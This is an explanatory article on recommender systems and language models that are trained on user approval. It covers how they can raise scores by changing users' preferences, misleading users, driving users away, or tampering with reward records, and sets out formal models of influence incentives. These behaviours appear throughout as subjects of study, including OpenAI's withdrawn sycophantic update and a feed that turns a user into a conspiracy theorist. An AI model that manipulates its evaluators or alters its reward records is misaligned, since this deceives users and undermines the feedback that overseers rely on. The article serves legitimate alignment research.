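# Optimizers that influence the preferences they are evaluated against: feedback loops and unfalsifiable objectives

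## Background: systems scored by the people they serve

Many computer systems choose what to show or tell people, and their developers adjust them based on how those people respond. A video feed ranks clips partly by what its viewers watched and liked before. A chatbot's developer may retrain it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In both cases, the system's success is measured by the approval of the people it serves.

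Scoring a system by the ratings of the people it serves works as long as the system doesn't change their tastes and opinions, but it may. A feed that shows someone many motorcycle videos can make that person like motorcycles more. Its ratings then go up even if its selection is no better. Such a system can raise its score by serving people better or by changing them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened. The problem comes up mainly in research on recommender systems, which pick items for feeds, shops and playlists, and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to people's preferences.

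### Policies, rewards and horizons

An optimizer is a system or training process that selects actions because they raise a score. It doesn't need wishes or plans to do this. A training process nudges a program many thousands of times towards whatever behaviour scored higher, and the program ends up doing what scores well.

A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. It may always pick the same action in a given situation, or it may assign probabilities, say 0.7 to one action and 0.3 to another. A reward function assigns a number to each step based on the situation, the action and the outcome. For chess, this function is easy to write. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, defines it as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. Under this function, a queen is valuable only insofar as it helps to win.

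The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the optimizer adds up rewards. In the standard form, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take as their starting point, the best policy π is the one with the highest value of

E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Here s₀ is the initial state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state that follows, and so on; R is the reward function, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen when the system follows π. The choice of H affects which actions are best. For a chess program with H = 1, all moves are equally good unless one ends the game immediately, because all the others earn 0. With a horizon of eighty moves, giving up the queen on move 20 can be the best move. A long horizon makes a loss now worthwhile if it leads to a larger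 gain later, and when people do the scoring, later rewards reflect any effect the system has had on those people in the meantime.

Van Roy notes that an accurate reward function is difficult and perhaps impossible to specify in complex settings. Nobody can write a one-line reward function for "a good article" or "a helpful answer", so developers ask people for their judgements or observe their behaviour. The evaluator is the person or group whose judgement supplies the score. The evaluator's standard is the set of preferences and beliefs by which they judge a result at a given time. Developers cannot observe this standard directly, so they work with approval, which is the recorded sign of a favourable judgement, such as a click, a rating or a chosen answer.

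### A recommender retrained on clicks and ratings

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, so the steps are open to inspection. The program gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the network at large, and drops duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes the user's record of likes, replies and shares and predicts how likely the user is to do each of fifteen things with each post. Liking, replying, clicking and lingering are among them, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The program then computes

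score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

with positive weights for actions like sharing and negative ones for actions like blocking. To take invented weights: if a like counts 1 and a block −20, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and sinks. After some adjustments, one of which holds back repeated posts by the same author, the highest scorers go on the screen.

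How users respond to the items they are shown becomes part of the data used for later predictions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this feedback loop as running from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure, and back to behaviour. X's engineers have removed every hand-engineered feature from the ranking model, so it relies on users' past engagement to determine what is relevant.

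Clicks and watch time are easy to collect but hard to interpret, so some companies also survey their users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey inside a short-video feed. Each day, Meta asks viewers in a random sample of sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they were just shown matches their interests. Its engineers correct for some people being more likely to answer than others, reduce the answers to two classes, and train a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's existing predictions. This lets them use a few thousand answers a day to estimate responses for all the viewers and videos the survey didn't cover. The predicted answer becomes one more input to the ranking, which modestly boosts videos with high predictions and demotes those with low ones.

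When Meta's new model, trained on survey responses, identified a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's earlier rules. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. However, Meta used the same survey question to train the model and as one of the measures of its success.

### A language model tuned on comparisons or reactions

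A language model is first trained to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company further trained the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and the model is updated to make the higher-scoring kind of response more likely.

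Traditionally those ratings go back to human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives any response a number r. Van Roy sets out the usual assumption about how picks relate to numbers, which for single responses A and B comes to

P(annotator picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

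If the reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts a 50% probability that a person would pick either one. If one response scores 1 point higher, the probability that a person would pick it is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model can then rate millions of responses that no person ever reads.

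A developer can also train a model on the reactions of the product's own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press on a response to leave a heart, but only about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response receives a heart. They then tuned a chatbot on that estimate, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI similarly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days.

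The two methods use different evaluators. Paid annotators follow written guidelines to rate the output of a product they may never use themselves. One answer can mislead them, but the product has little chance to change their tastes over months. It has much more opportunity to change the tastes of users, who keep using it. Han and colleagues had a good reason to switch to users, because trained annotators may not care about the same things as ordinary users. They also describe the hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself.

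### Approval, preference and welfare

A heart or a click records what a person did, a preference is what the person wants, and welfare is how well the person's life goes. Lerman warns against treating these as interchangeable, because what people do may not be what they want. Lerman adds that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems that learn from behaviour tend to pick up the reactions.

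The three can differ even when the rating is sincere. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health raised satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her worries, and in time Alice routinely eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

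Suppose the developer now asks Alice for a rating. She sincerely gives a high one, which matches her current preference but conflicts with the one she started with. She had tried to protect that original preference against exactly this, and the earlier Alice might well find the outcome horrifying. Her welfare has probably fallen too, at least the part that depends on her health. Someone could still side with the later Alice, who worries less, and the ratings can't settle which Alice to side with because they all come from the later one.

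### Three jobs at once, and a reading app

Alice's assistant, the video feed and the chatbot each model people, affect them, and are scored by them. If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem mostly goes away. A weather forecaster models the atmosphere and is scored against the next day's weather, but the forecast doesn't affect the weather. A private tutor models a pupil and deliberately changes the pupil, but an outside examiner grades the exam.

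The arguments ahead use a made-up example. A reading app has 1,000 users. Every morning it selects articles for each user, and every evening it asks them whether they liked the day's selection and records a yes or a no. The operator retrains the app on the accumulated answers. All users answer honestly every day, so none of the problems in the example come from missing or dishonest answers.

Here the state includes the articles on offer and each user's history of reading and answers. An action is one day's set of selections, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action given the state. The reward for a day is the share of users who say yes, so if 620 of 1,000 do, it is 0.62. Each yes is approval, and the standard behind it is the mix of interests, opinions and beliefs that led that user to say yes. The app has no direct record of this standard. The operator chooses the horizon H, which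 is the number of days over which rewards are added up, such as 1 to count only tonight's answers or 30 to count a month's.

Without the app, users' standards would still have developed through other reading, friends, or a new job. That development is the baseline, and influence is any difference between it and how a standard develops with the app. The term does not imply harm or intent. A user who discovers a love of astronomy through the app has been influenced, and nobody need regret it. The operator never observes the baseline for someone who has the app, and the evening question does not cover it. Meta's survey is a similar real example, but it reaches only a sample of viewers, and its answers are one input among many.

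### Where the worry entered AI research

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the worry widely known in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considered algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item in the feed, and argued that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find items the user likes.

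A feed can get more clicks from a user who becomes more predictable, even if it gets no better at guessing. If a user wants politics on half of all days and sport on the other half, and the feed cannot detect which kind of day it is, its best single guess earns a click half the time. If the same user comes to want politics nine days in ten, showing politics every day earns a click 90% of the time. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

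In August 2019, shortly before the book appeared, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Russell's research centre CHAI, and Olaf Groth called for a regulatory body that would put feed algorithms through digital clinical trials before release, arguing that these algorithms can modify preferences (CHAI, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms*, 2019). In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell wrote more cautiously that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already do for existing powers. He also asked whether the machine should help the person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two.

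The 2019 passage is now dated, and it conflates a claim about incentives with a claim about what feeds had already done to politics. The incentive is real if the feed is optimized over more than a single click and can shift what the user wants easily enough. The political claim needs separate evidence, which Freitas-Groff (2021) requested in a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Freitas-Groff accepted the logic for a sufficiently sophisticated system, but expected that with the algorithms of the day, any gain from making people predictable would be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like. Carroll and colleagues have since modeled the incentive formally, and experimenters have measured how far such systems shift people's views.

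Freitas-Groff also raised a difficulty about what would count as evidence. When a feed introduces someone to a new channel, their next few clicks become easier to predict, but the feed may have changed what they know about without changing what they want.

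## Changing the evaluator compared with deceiving, selecting and persuading

The user in Freitas-Groff's example might also have found the new channel without the feed. Classifying such cases requires an exact definition of influence.

### Influence as a difference between two paths

Carroll and colleagues write θ for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate a result, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In other words, θ is the evaluator's standard, with passing moods included. Over H steps it follows a path θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}. Nobody can predict a person's tastes exactly, so a policy only makes some paths more probable and others less. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with π_noop, a policy of inaction under which the system does nothing at every step. The policy π influences the standard if

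P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Here P(… | π) is the probability of each path when the system follows π. Suppose a reader who prefers science to politics would, without the reading app, have a 10% chance of preferring politics a month later. If the app raises that chance to 25%, it has influenced the reader. The definition compares whole paths, not only their endpoints, so the app has also influenced the reader if it makes a craze for politics in the second week more likely but leaves the chance at the end of the month at 10%. Influence can also keep a reader's tastes from changing, as when the app's steady supply of science prevents a drift towards politics that would otherwise have happened.

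A system can influence its evaluator without benefiting from the change. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender serves clickbait, which gets clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations, so later rewards fall. Accidental side effects also count as influence. An app rewarded only for choosing articles at random would probably broaden some readers' tastes, although this would not increase its reward.

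Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a narrower notion, which they call user tampering. They compare the actual policy with the one the same training process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The actual policy exploits user tampering if it recommends something different in at least one situation. An app that shows gardening articles to gardeners and makes them keener gardeners influences them, but it doesn't exploit user tampering if training would have led it to show the same articles even without that effect.

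The formula above gives only a yes or a no, and for a system that people use daily the answer will nearly always be yes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes measuring the size of the change. At each step, it measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, and it caps both the sum of these distances and the largest single one. Comparing expected values can miss a change, however. If the app is equally likely to push a reader to the political left or right by the same amount, the expected position doesn't move and the measured distance is zero, while a comparison of the full probabilities would show the change.

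### What would have happened without the system

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to a system, so comparing people before and after they use it doesn't show how much it changed them. Suppose the share of the reading app's users who enjoy political articles rises from 30% to 45% during an election campaign. If the share rises from 30% to 42% among similar people who don't have the app, the app accounts for 3 of the 15 points.

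Inaction is harder to define for the app itself, because it has to show something, and even a list of the newest articles favours some subjects over others. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers who study how algorithms amplify content have used several baselines: a newest-first feed, a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. Comparison with a newest-first feed measures what the ranking adds, while comparison with no platform measures what the whole product adds. In their clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would serve it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

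The problem is worse when people already use the system. If the operator switches the reading app off tonight for half of its users, comparing the two halves will show what the app does from now on, but both halves have already been affected by five years of use. To measure that earlier effect, the operator would need people who never had the app, and they may differ in age or interests, or may have picked up its users' tastes from friends. The operator would also have to ask people what they like. Kanwal and Tran point to decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering, so asking may change the preferences being measured.

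Randomly assigning newcomers avoids some of these problems, but not those involving the friends or the questions. Kasirzadeh and Evans think researchers still need to understand much better how preferences shift for reasons other than the content people consume. Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a theoretical tool, and argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where that policy is especially hard to define.

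### Five ways to raise the reading app's score

Changing people is only one way to raise a score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Besides predicting better, it can make its users more predictable, not only by changing their interests, as in Russell's argument, but also by driving some of them away. Misleading users and altering the record of the score are further possibilities. With invented numbers, each of these could take the reading app's score from 0.62 to 0.70:

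| How the score rises | What happens in the reading app | What happens to users' standards |
|---|---|---|
| Better service | The app learns that cyclists want route maps, and 80 more users say yes | Nothing |
| Driving users away | 200 users leave, only 60 of whom used to say yes, so 560 of the remaining 800 say yes | Nothing, but the mix of users changes |
| Misleading users | A false "fact-checked" label wins over 80 users who care about accuracy | Beliefs change and preferences stay |
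| Changing what users want | Months of celebrity stories give 80 users a taste for them | Preferences change |
| Altering the record | The software stores 80 "no" answers as "yes" | Nothing |

The operator sees 0.70 in every row. Driving users away is the easiest to detect, because the number of people saying yes has dropped from 620 to 560 while the score has gone up. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This may register as an improvement in a recommender's performance. It can happen without any user's standard changing, although an operator who treats the whole user base as a single evaluator will see that evaluator's tastes change. Following the same 1,000 people, including those who leave, separates changes in who is using the system from changes in users' standards.

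Misleading users is harder to distinguish from changing what they want, because both change the standard, which includes beliefs as well as preferences. One test is to remove the false label and explain the mistake. The 80 users who care about accuracy should then go back to saying no, while users who have come to enjoy celebrity stories should carry on enjoying them, since nobody told them anything false. The test can fail if a falsehood still affects users after it is corrected. Some may have started reading a column because of the label, grown fond of it, and stopped minding that nobody checked the facts.

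Carroll and colleagues think it would generally be strange to call a change in someone's beliefs about the world a change in their reward function. But current methods of learning reward functions from feedback mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. Kanwal and Tran use separate variables for beliefs and preferences, but in practice a system has to infer both from what people do and say. The reading app's nightly yes-or-no answer provides far too little information to separate them.

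### Tampering with the record and tampering with the user

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent may interfere with the reward function itself, which in the reading app could mean rewriting the formula so that a "no" counts as a yes. It may also interfere with the information that reaches the function, for example by deleting "no" answers before the software counts them. The paper gives a partly real example: some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

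Everitt and colleagues would also count some effects on people as reward tampering. In their view, social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process if they sway users' emotions to collect more likes, as Russell has suggested, and if their intended task is to serve useful content. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. In a recommender, they argue, the reward function is an explicit rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and manipulating a user doesn't change that rule. The user is part of the environment the system acts on, and manipulation changes how that environment responds to the next recommendation, so they call it "transition tampering".

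The disagreement matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden facts the agent should be learning about do not affect the states it observes next. A recommender violates this assumption by design, since users' hidden tastes determine their next clicks, and it learns from those clicks. Without the clicks, it could not find out what anyone likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore conclude that these remedies do not carry over to recommenders.

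Their distinction is more useful for the reading app. An inspector who compared users' answers with the stored ones would find the 80 altered records. If the app had changed 80 people's tastes instead, the inspector would find that every stored yes matched the user's real answer.

### Goodhart's law and self-fulfilling prophecies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the reading app starts sending users only three short articles because they then say yes more often. They have less to object to, even though they would rather have had a long article. The score rises, but the users' standard hasn't changed, and the app now meets it less well.

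When the app gives people a taste for celebrity stories, their yes still accurately reports what they want that evening, but what they want has changed. This overlaps with Goodhart's law if the operator aimed to serve the tastes people had at the start, because tonight's yes is then a poor measure of success. But an operator who looks for Goodhart's law by checking whether the answers are sincere will miss this case. Krueger and colleagues trace the problem to how people set the task. The designers gave the system the goal of accurate prediction but didn't specify which means they would accept.

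A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because someone made it. Krueger and colleagues mention an investor who announces that an asset will rise and so drives up its price. The reading app could do the same by predicting that an article will be the most read of the day and putting it at the top of everyone's list. The forecast comes true, but users may dislike the article as much as they would have otherwise. A self-fulfilling prophecy influences the standard only when it is about users' tastes, as when the app predicts that a user will come to love chess and the chess articles it recommends as a result bring this about.

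### Persuasion by good reasons

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counts as persuasion any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour.

This 2026 paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. By this definition, a training process that arrives by chance at the false "fact-checked" label misleads people, but it deceives them only if its behavior counts as deliberate.

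The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two criteria can give different results. Suppose the reading app openly announces that it will show pictures of cakes every morning to make people hungry for its baking column. Its users are fully aware of the method, but it still works on their appetite rather than their reasoning.

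All of these count as influence if they alter the path of the standard. Suppose the app shows a reader a well-sourced article that convinces them the diet column they used to enjoy is wrong, and they start saying no to the column. The app has influenced that reader for the better, and its score has dropped somewhat. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. An app rewarded for keeping tastes fixed would do best by hiding the article.

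### A teacher, a therapist, an alarm and a song

A teacher changes what pupils believe and often what they like. This influence is large compared with no teaching. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor, and by that measure an AI that taught exactly as the human would have has no influence. Both answers are correct for their baselines. Teaching also shows how closely beliefs and preferences are tied. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

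Clients go to therapists to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues write that the main value of therapy chatbots and educational assistants may be their beneficial influence. Inaction isn't neutral either, because a client who avoids crowds may come to avoid more and more situations if the therapist does nothing. But therapy has already changed the client by the time they rate it, and a therapist who had made the client dependent might receive the same grateful rating.

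A collision alarm affects its own data without changing anyone's standard. It predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the prediction turns out false. Krueger and colleagues consider this effect desirable because it serves the goal of fewer collisions. If 100 warnings prevent 95 crashes, an operator who scores the alarm on accuracy will give it 5%, but the drivers wanted to avoid crashing both before and after the warnings. The alarm's effect counts as influence only if it also changes how drivers judge things, for instance by leading them to trust the alarm and watch the road less.

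The song that grows on a listener is the hardest of these cases. An app plays it ten times, and by the tenth the listener loves it. Perhaps they always liked slow, layered music and needed several hearings to notice that this song fit, in which case they learned about the song and their taste stayed the same. Or perhaps repetition created a new taste. The listener may also have had little existing preference to change. Kanwal and Tran cite research on how choosing something can make people value it more, an effect that is most common when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. By the fortieth play the listener may be sick of the song, and it is debatable whether that is a new preference or the same one after too many plays. Carroll and colleagues leave such questions open. Under their definition, whether the song changed the listener's preferences depends on a prior decision about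 what belongs in θ and what belongs to the outside situation.

### The same numbers for a trainer and a conspiracy feed

Whether a system has influenced people is a factual question once someone has chosen a baseline and decided what belongs in the standard, even if the evidence is hard to get. Those choices involve judgements about what matters, and establishing that the system influenced people doesn't settle whether the influence was good.

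Carroll and colleagues show this with two examples. In the first, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise or leave her alone when she is tired. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the trainer has got her moving, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired again. In the second, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 beforehand and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. The two models have identical states, actions, rewards and transitions. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, but no general rule based only on the mathematics can treat them differently.

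One reply is that a fuller description would separate the two cases by including whatever distinguishes them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant or get people to express it as rewards. Even Diana's case is open to dispute, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Whether the trainer helped her could depend on whether she had agreed to the nudges in advance or whether what it told her was true, and the model of her case includes neither fact.

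## When changing people's preferences raises the score

Diana and Bob both object at first to what the system does, and both approve of it once it has changed their preferences. If the system's score is the sum of their approval over time, the later approval may outweigh the early objections. To work out whether it does, we need a model in which people's preferences can change.

### A decision process with a changeable standard

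Researchers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to people whose standards change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as the articles on offer
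- Θ, the possible standards of the evaluator, with θ standing for any one of them
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of moving to state s′ and standard θ′ after action a, starting from s and θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each standard

The rule T covers both the world and the person, so a single action can show a reader an article and change their taste for the next one. Each standard has its own reward function, so the same event can receive two different values. For example, a reader might value a political article at 0 today and at 1 a month from now.

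An ordinary Markov decision process is a DR-MDP with only one standard in Θ. With two or more, the designer has to choose which standard values each step. If the reward is a click or a nightly yes, the person's standard at that moment supplies it. The reward at step t is then r_t = R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and the system maximizes the expected value of

U_RT = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight candidate objectives they compare, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly maximize it. They also argue that the most straightforward way of treating the person's standard as part of the state, while keeping a single reward function, gives the same sum. A designer who does this has decided, perhaps without noticing, that only the current standard counts.

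An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the standard. In symbols, for every optimal policy π*,

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

If even one of the best policies leaves people as they would have been anyway, there is no incentive. The definition doesn't require that changing the person raises the score, so it also covers accidental side effects, like those of the app that picks articles at random. In Bob's case, though, the higher score comes from his changed standard.

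### Bob and the conspiracy feed, step by step

Bob begins with his natural standard. At each step the system either exposes him to conspiracy theories, which gives him the influenced standard at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. His payoffs are the same as Diana's:

| Bob's standard at that step | Reward for exposing him | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
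| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Exposing him at every step earns −100 once and 100 at each of the remaining steps, or −100 + 100(H − 1) in total. Leaving him alone earns 10H. With one step, that is −100 against 10, and with two steps it is 0 against 20. With three it is 100 against 30, and every further step widens the gap by 90. Influence therefore pays once the horizon is at least three steps. (A table in the paper's appendix has it paying from two, which these payoffs don't support.)

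The result doesn't depend much on Bob valuing being left alone at 10 per step. If he valued it at 90, exposing him would still score higher, but only with a horizon of more than twenty steps.

The −100 is easier to dispute. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should rate the first exposure at −1,000, or low enough to cancel all the later approval. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the earlier Bob may exaggerate his rating to get his way, the later Bob may too, and neither has a reason to stop. The researchers also question whether ratings from two versions of a person are on the same scale.

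Another of their examples shows how much the best policy depends on that scale. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced scores them 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by the same margin. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight, and 25 on the last, for a total of 185. Neither version of the person wants this policy, but it is the best one under real-time reward, only because the changed person scores everything higher.

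### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs. There are finitely many states and two standards, the original θ_A and a changed θ_B. Every action has a certain outcome. Only a particular act of influence leads from θ_A to θ_B, and nothing leads back. The long-run average reward of a policy π, starting from state s and standard θ, is

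r̄(π, s, θ) = limit, as h grows, of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{h−1}) / h

Let s_B be the state just after the act of influence, and let ε be some positive number. Suppose there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the standard. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently large horizon H. In words, if the system can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then with enough steps every best policy changes the person.

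In the proof, the system takes a limited number of steps to reach the point of influence and carry the influence out, so it can lose only a limited amount of reward in doing so. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds that loss.

Suppose the reading app could spend 30 days showing celebrity stories that its users don't yet like. The share who say yes falls from 0.62 to 0.50 during those days, then rises to 0.65 and stays there because their tastes have changed. The app loses 30 × 0.12 = 3.6 in total reward over the 30 days and gains 0.03 on each later day, so it takes another 120 days to recover the loss. Changing tastes therefore scores higher than leaving them alone only if the operator adds up rewards over more than 150 days.

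The theorem holds however small the daily gain and however large the initial loss, so long as the loss is finite. But the "sufficiently large" horizon it requires might be ten years. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may never find. And people's preferences sometimes change back. Bob's do whenever the system does nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover him, although the same arithmetic applies.

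### Clickbait and other problems with short horizons

Shortening the horizon is an obvious but partial remedy. With H = 1, exposing the natural Bob scores −100 and inaction scores 10, so the best policy leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies, exposure scores 100 and inaction −100, so the system keeps exposing him.

Some influence also raises the score immediately, as in the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues. With invented numbers for the reading app, honest headlines score 0.62, the fraction of users who say yes, and exaggerated ones score 0.70. Once users have seen through the exaggeration, no selection scores more than 0.40. An app that maximizes only the first day's score will exaggerate. Over two days, exaggerating on the first day gives a total of at most 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10, while honest headlines on both days give 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24.

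Even the two-day app gets its highest total, 1.32, by exaggerating on the second day, when there is no later reward to lose. This depends on the horizon having a fixed end. If the app instead makes a new two-day plan every morning, it doesn't exaggerate, because it never reaches the last day of a plan.

Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for long-term objectives: optimizing only for clicks or watch time may exploit passing impulses and often reduces lasting satisfaction and trust. Researchers are still building systems with long-term objectives, such as the one in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026).

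But a longer horizon that removes the reward for clickbait may introduce a reward for something slower, such as building a habit that users later find hard to break. Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of a longer horizon: it allows kinds of influence that take many steps, it leaves more time to make up for reward lost while influencing users, and it counts delayed harm in the score. The first two can raise the reward for influence and the third can lower it, so there need not be a single horizon length at which the incentive to influence users appears or disappears.

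In one of their constructed cases, inaction earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and scores worse than inaction with two to five. It scores better with six to fifteen steps, and worse again from sixteen on. They also construct a case in which the best choice alternates between odd and even horizons, however long the horizon gets, though they don't expect real systems to behave like that.

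It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. By 2016, YouTube was choosing each video for its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in the whole session. The program made one choice at a time, but the number it maximized included what happened after that choice. The reading app could likewise pick each morning's articles by how many yes answers they are likely to bring over the next month.

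Suppose the operator repeatedly deploys such an app, records the results and retrains the predictor. Carroll and colleagues show that each round then works like a step of a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions become accurate enough, the process reaches the same policy as explicit long-range planning. Real platforms differ from this because their predictions are rough, their users and content keep changing, and they filter and reorder the results. Still, to find the effective horizon, an operator should look at the period the metric covers, not only at how many steps the program plans.

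### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A highest-scoring policy that changes people's preferences is a problem in practice only if training finds it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" from a learner that would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

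The reading app has an incentive to drive away people who are hard to please, because its score goes up when they leave. This incentive may stay hidden if the training method only relates today's articles to tonight's answers, since nothing in that data connects the articles with who is still using the app next month. If the operator then compares several versions of the app at the end of each month and keeps the best, the comparison can reveal the incentive. Even then, the app may not pursue it, perhaps because predicting who will leave is too difficult or because better predictions bring a larger gain.

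Hiding an incentive is a normal part of machine learning. A model could do better on its final test by memorizing the answers, so researchers keep the test data out of training. Krueger and colleagues worry about cases where developers don't know an incentive is present, or don't know which feature of their method is hiding it. A harmless-looking change to the method could then alter the system's behaviour even though its stated goal stays the same.

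### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tasks to find out which methods reveal such incentives to a learner. The tasks are simple enough that the learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's expected penalty. The program fails the test if it makes this bad guess to get an easier task later.

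The second task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the program to count only the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

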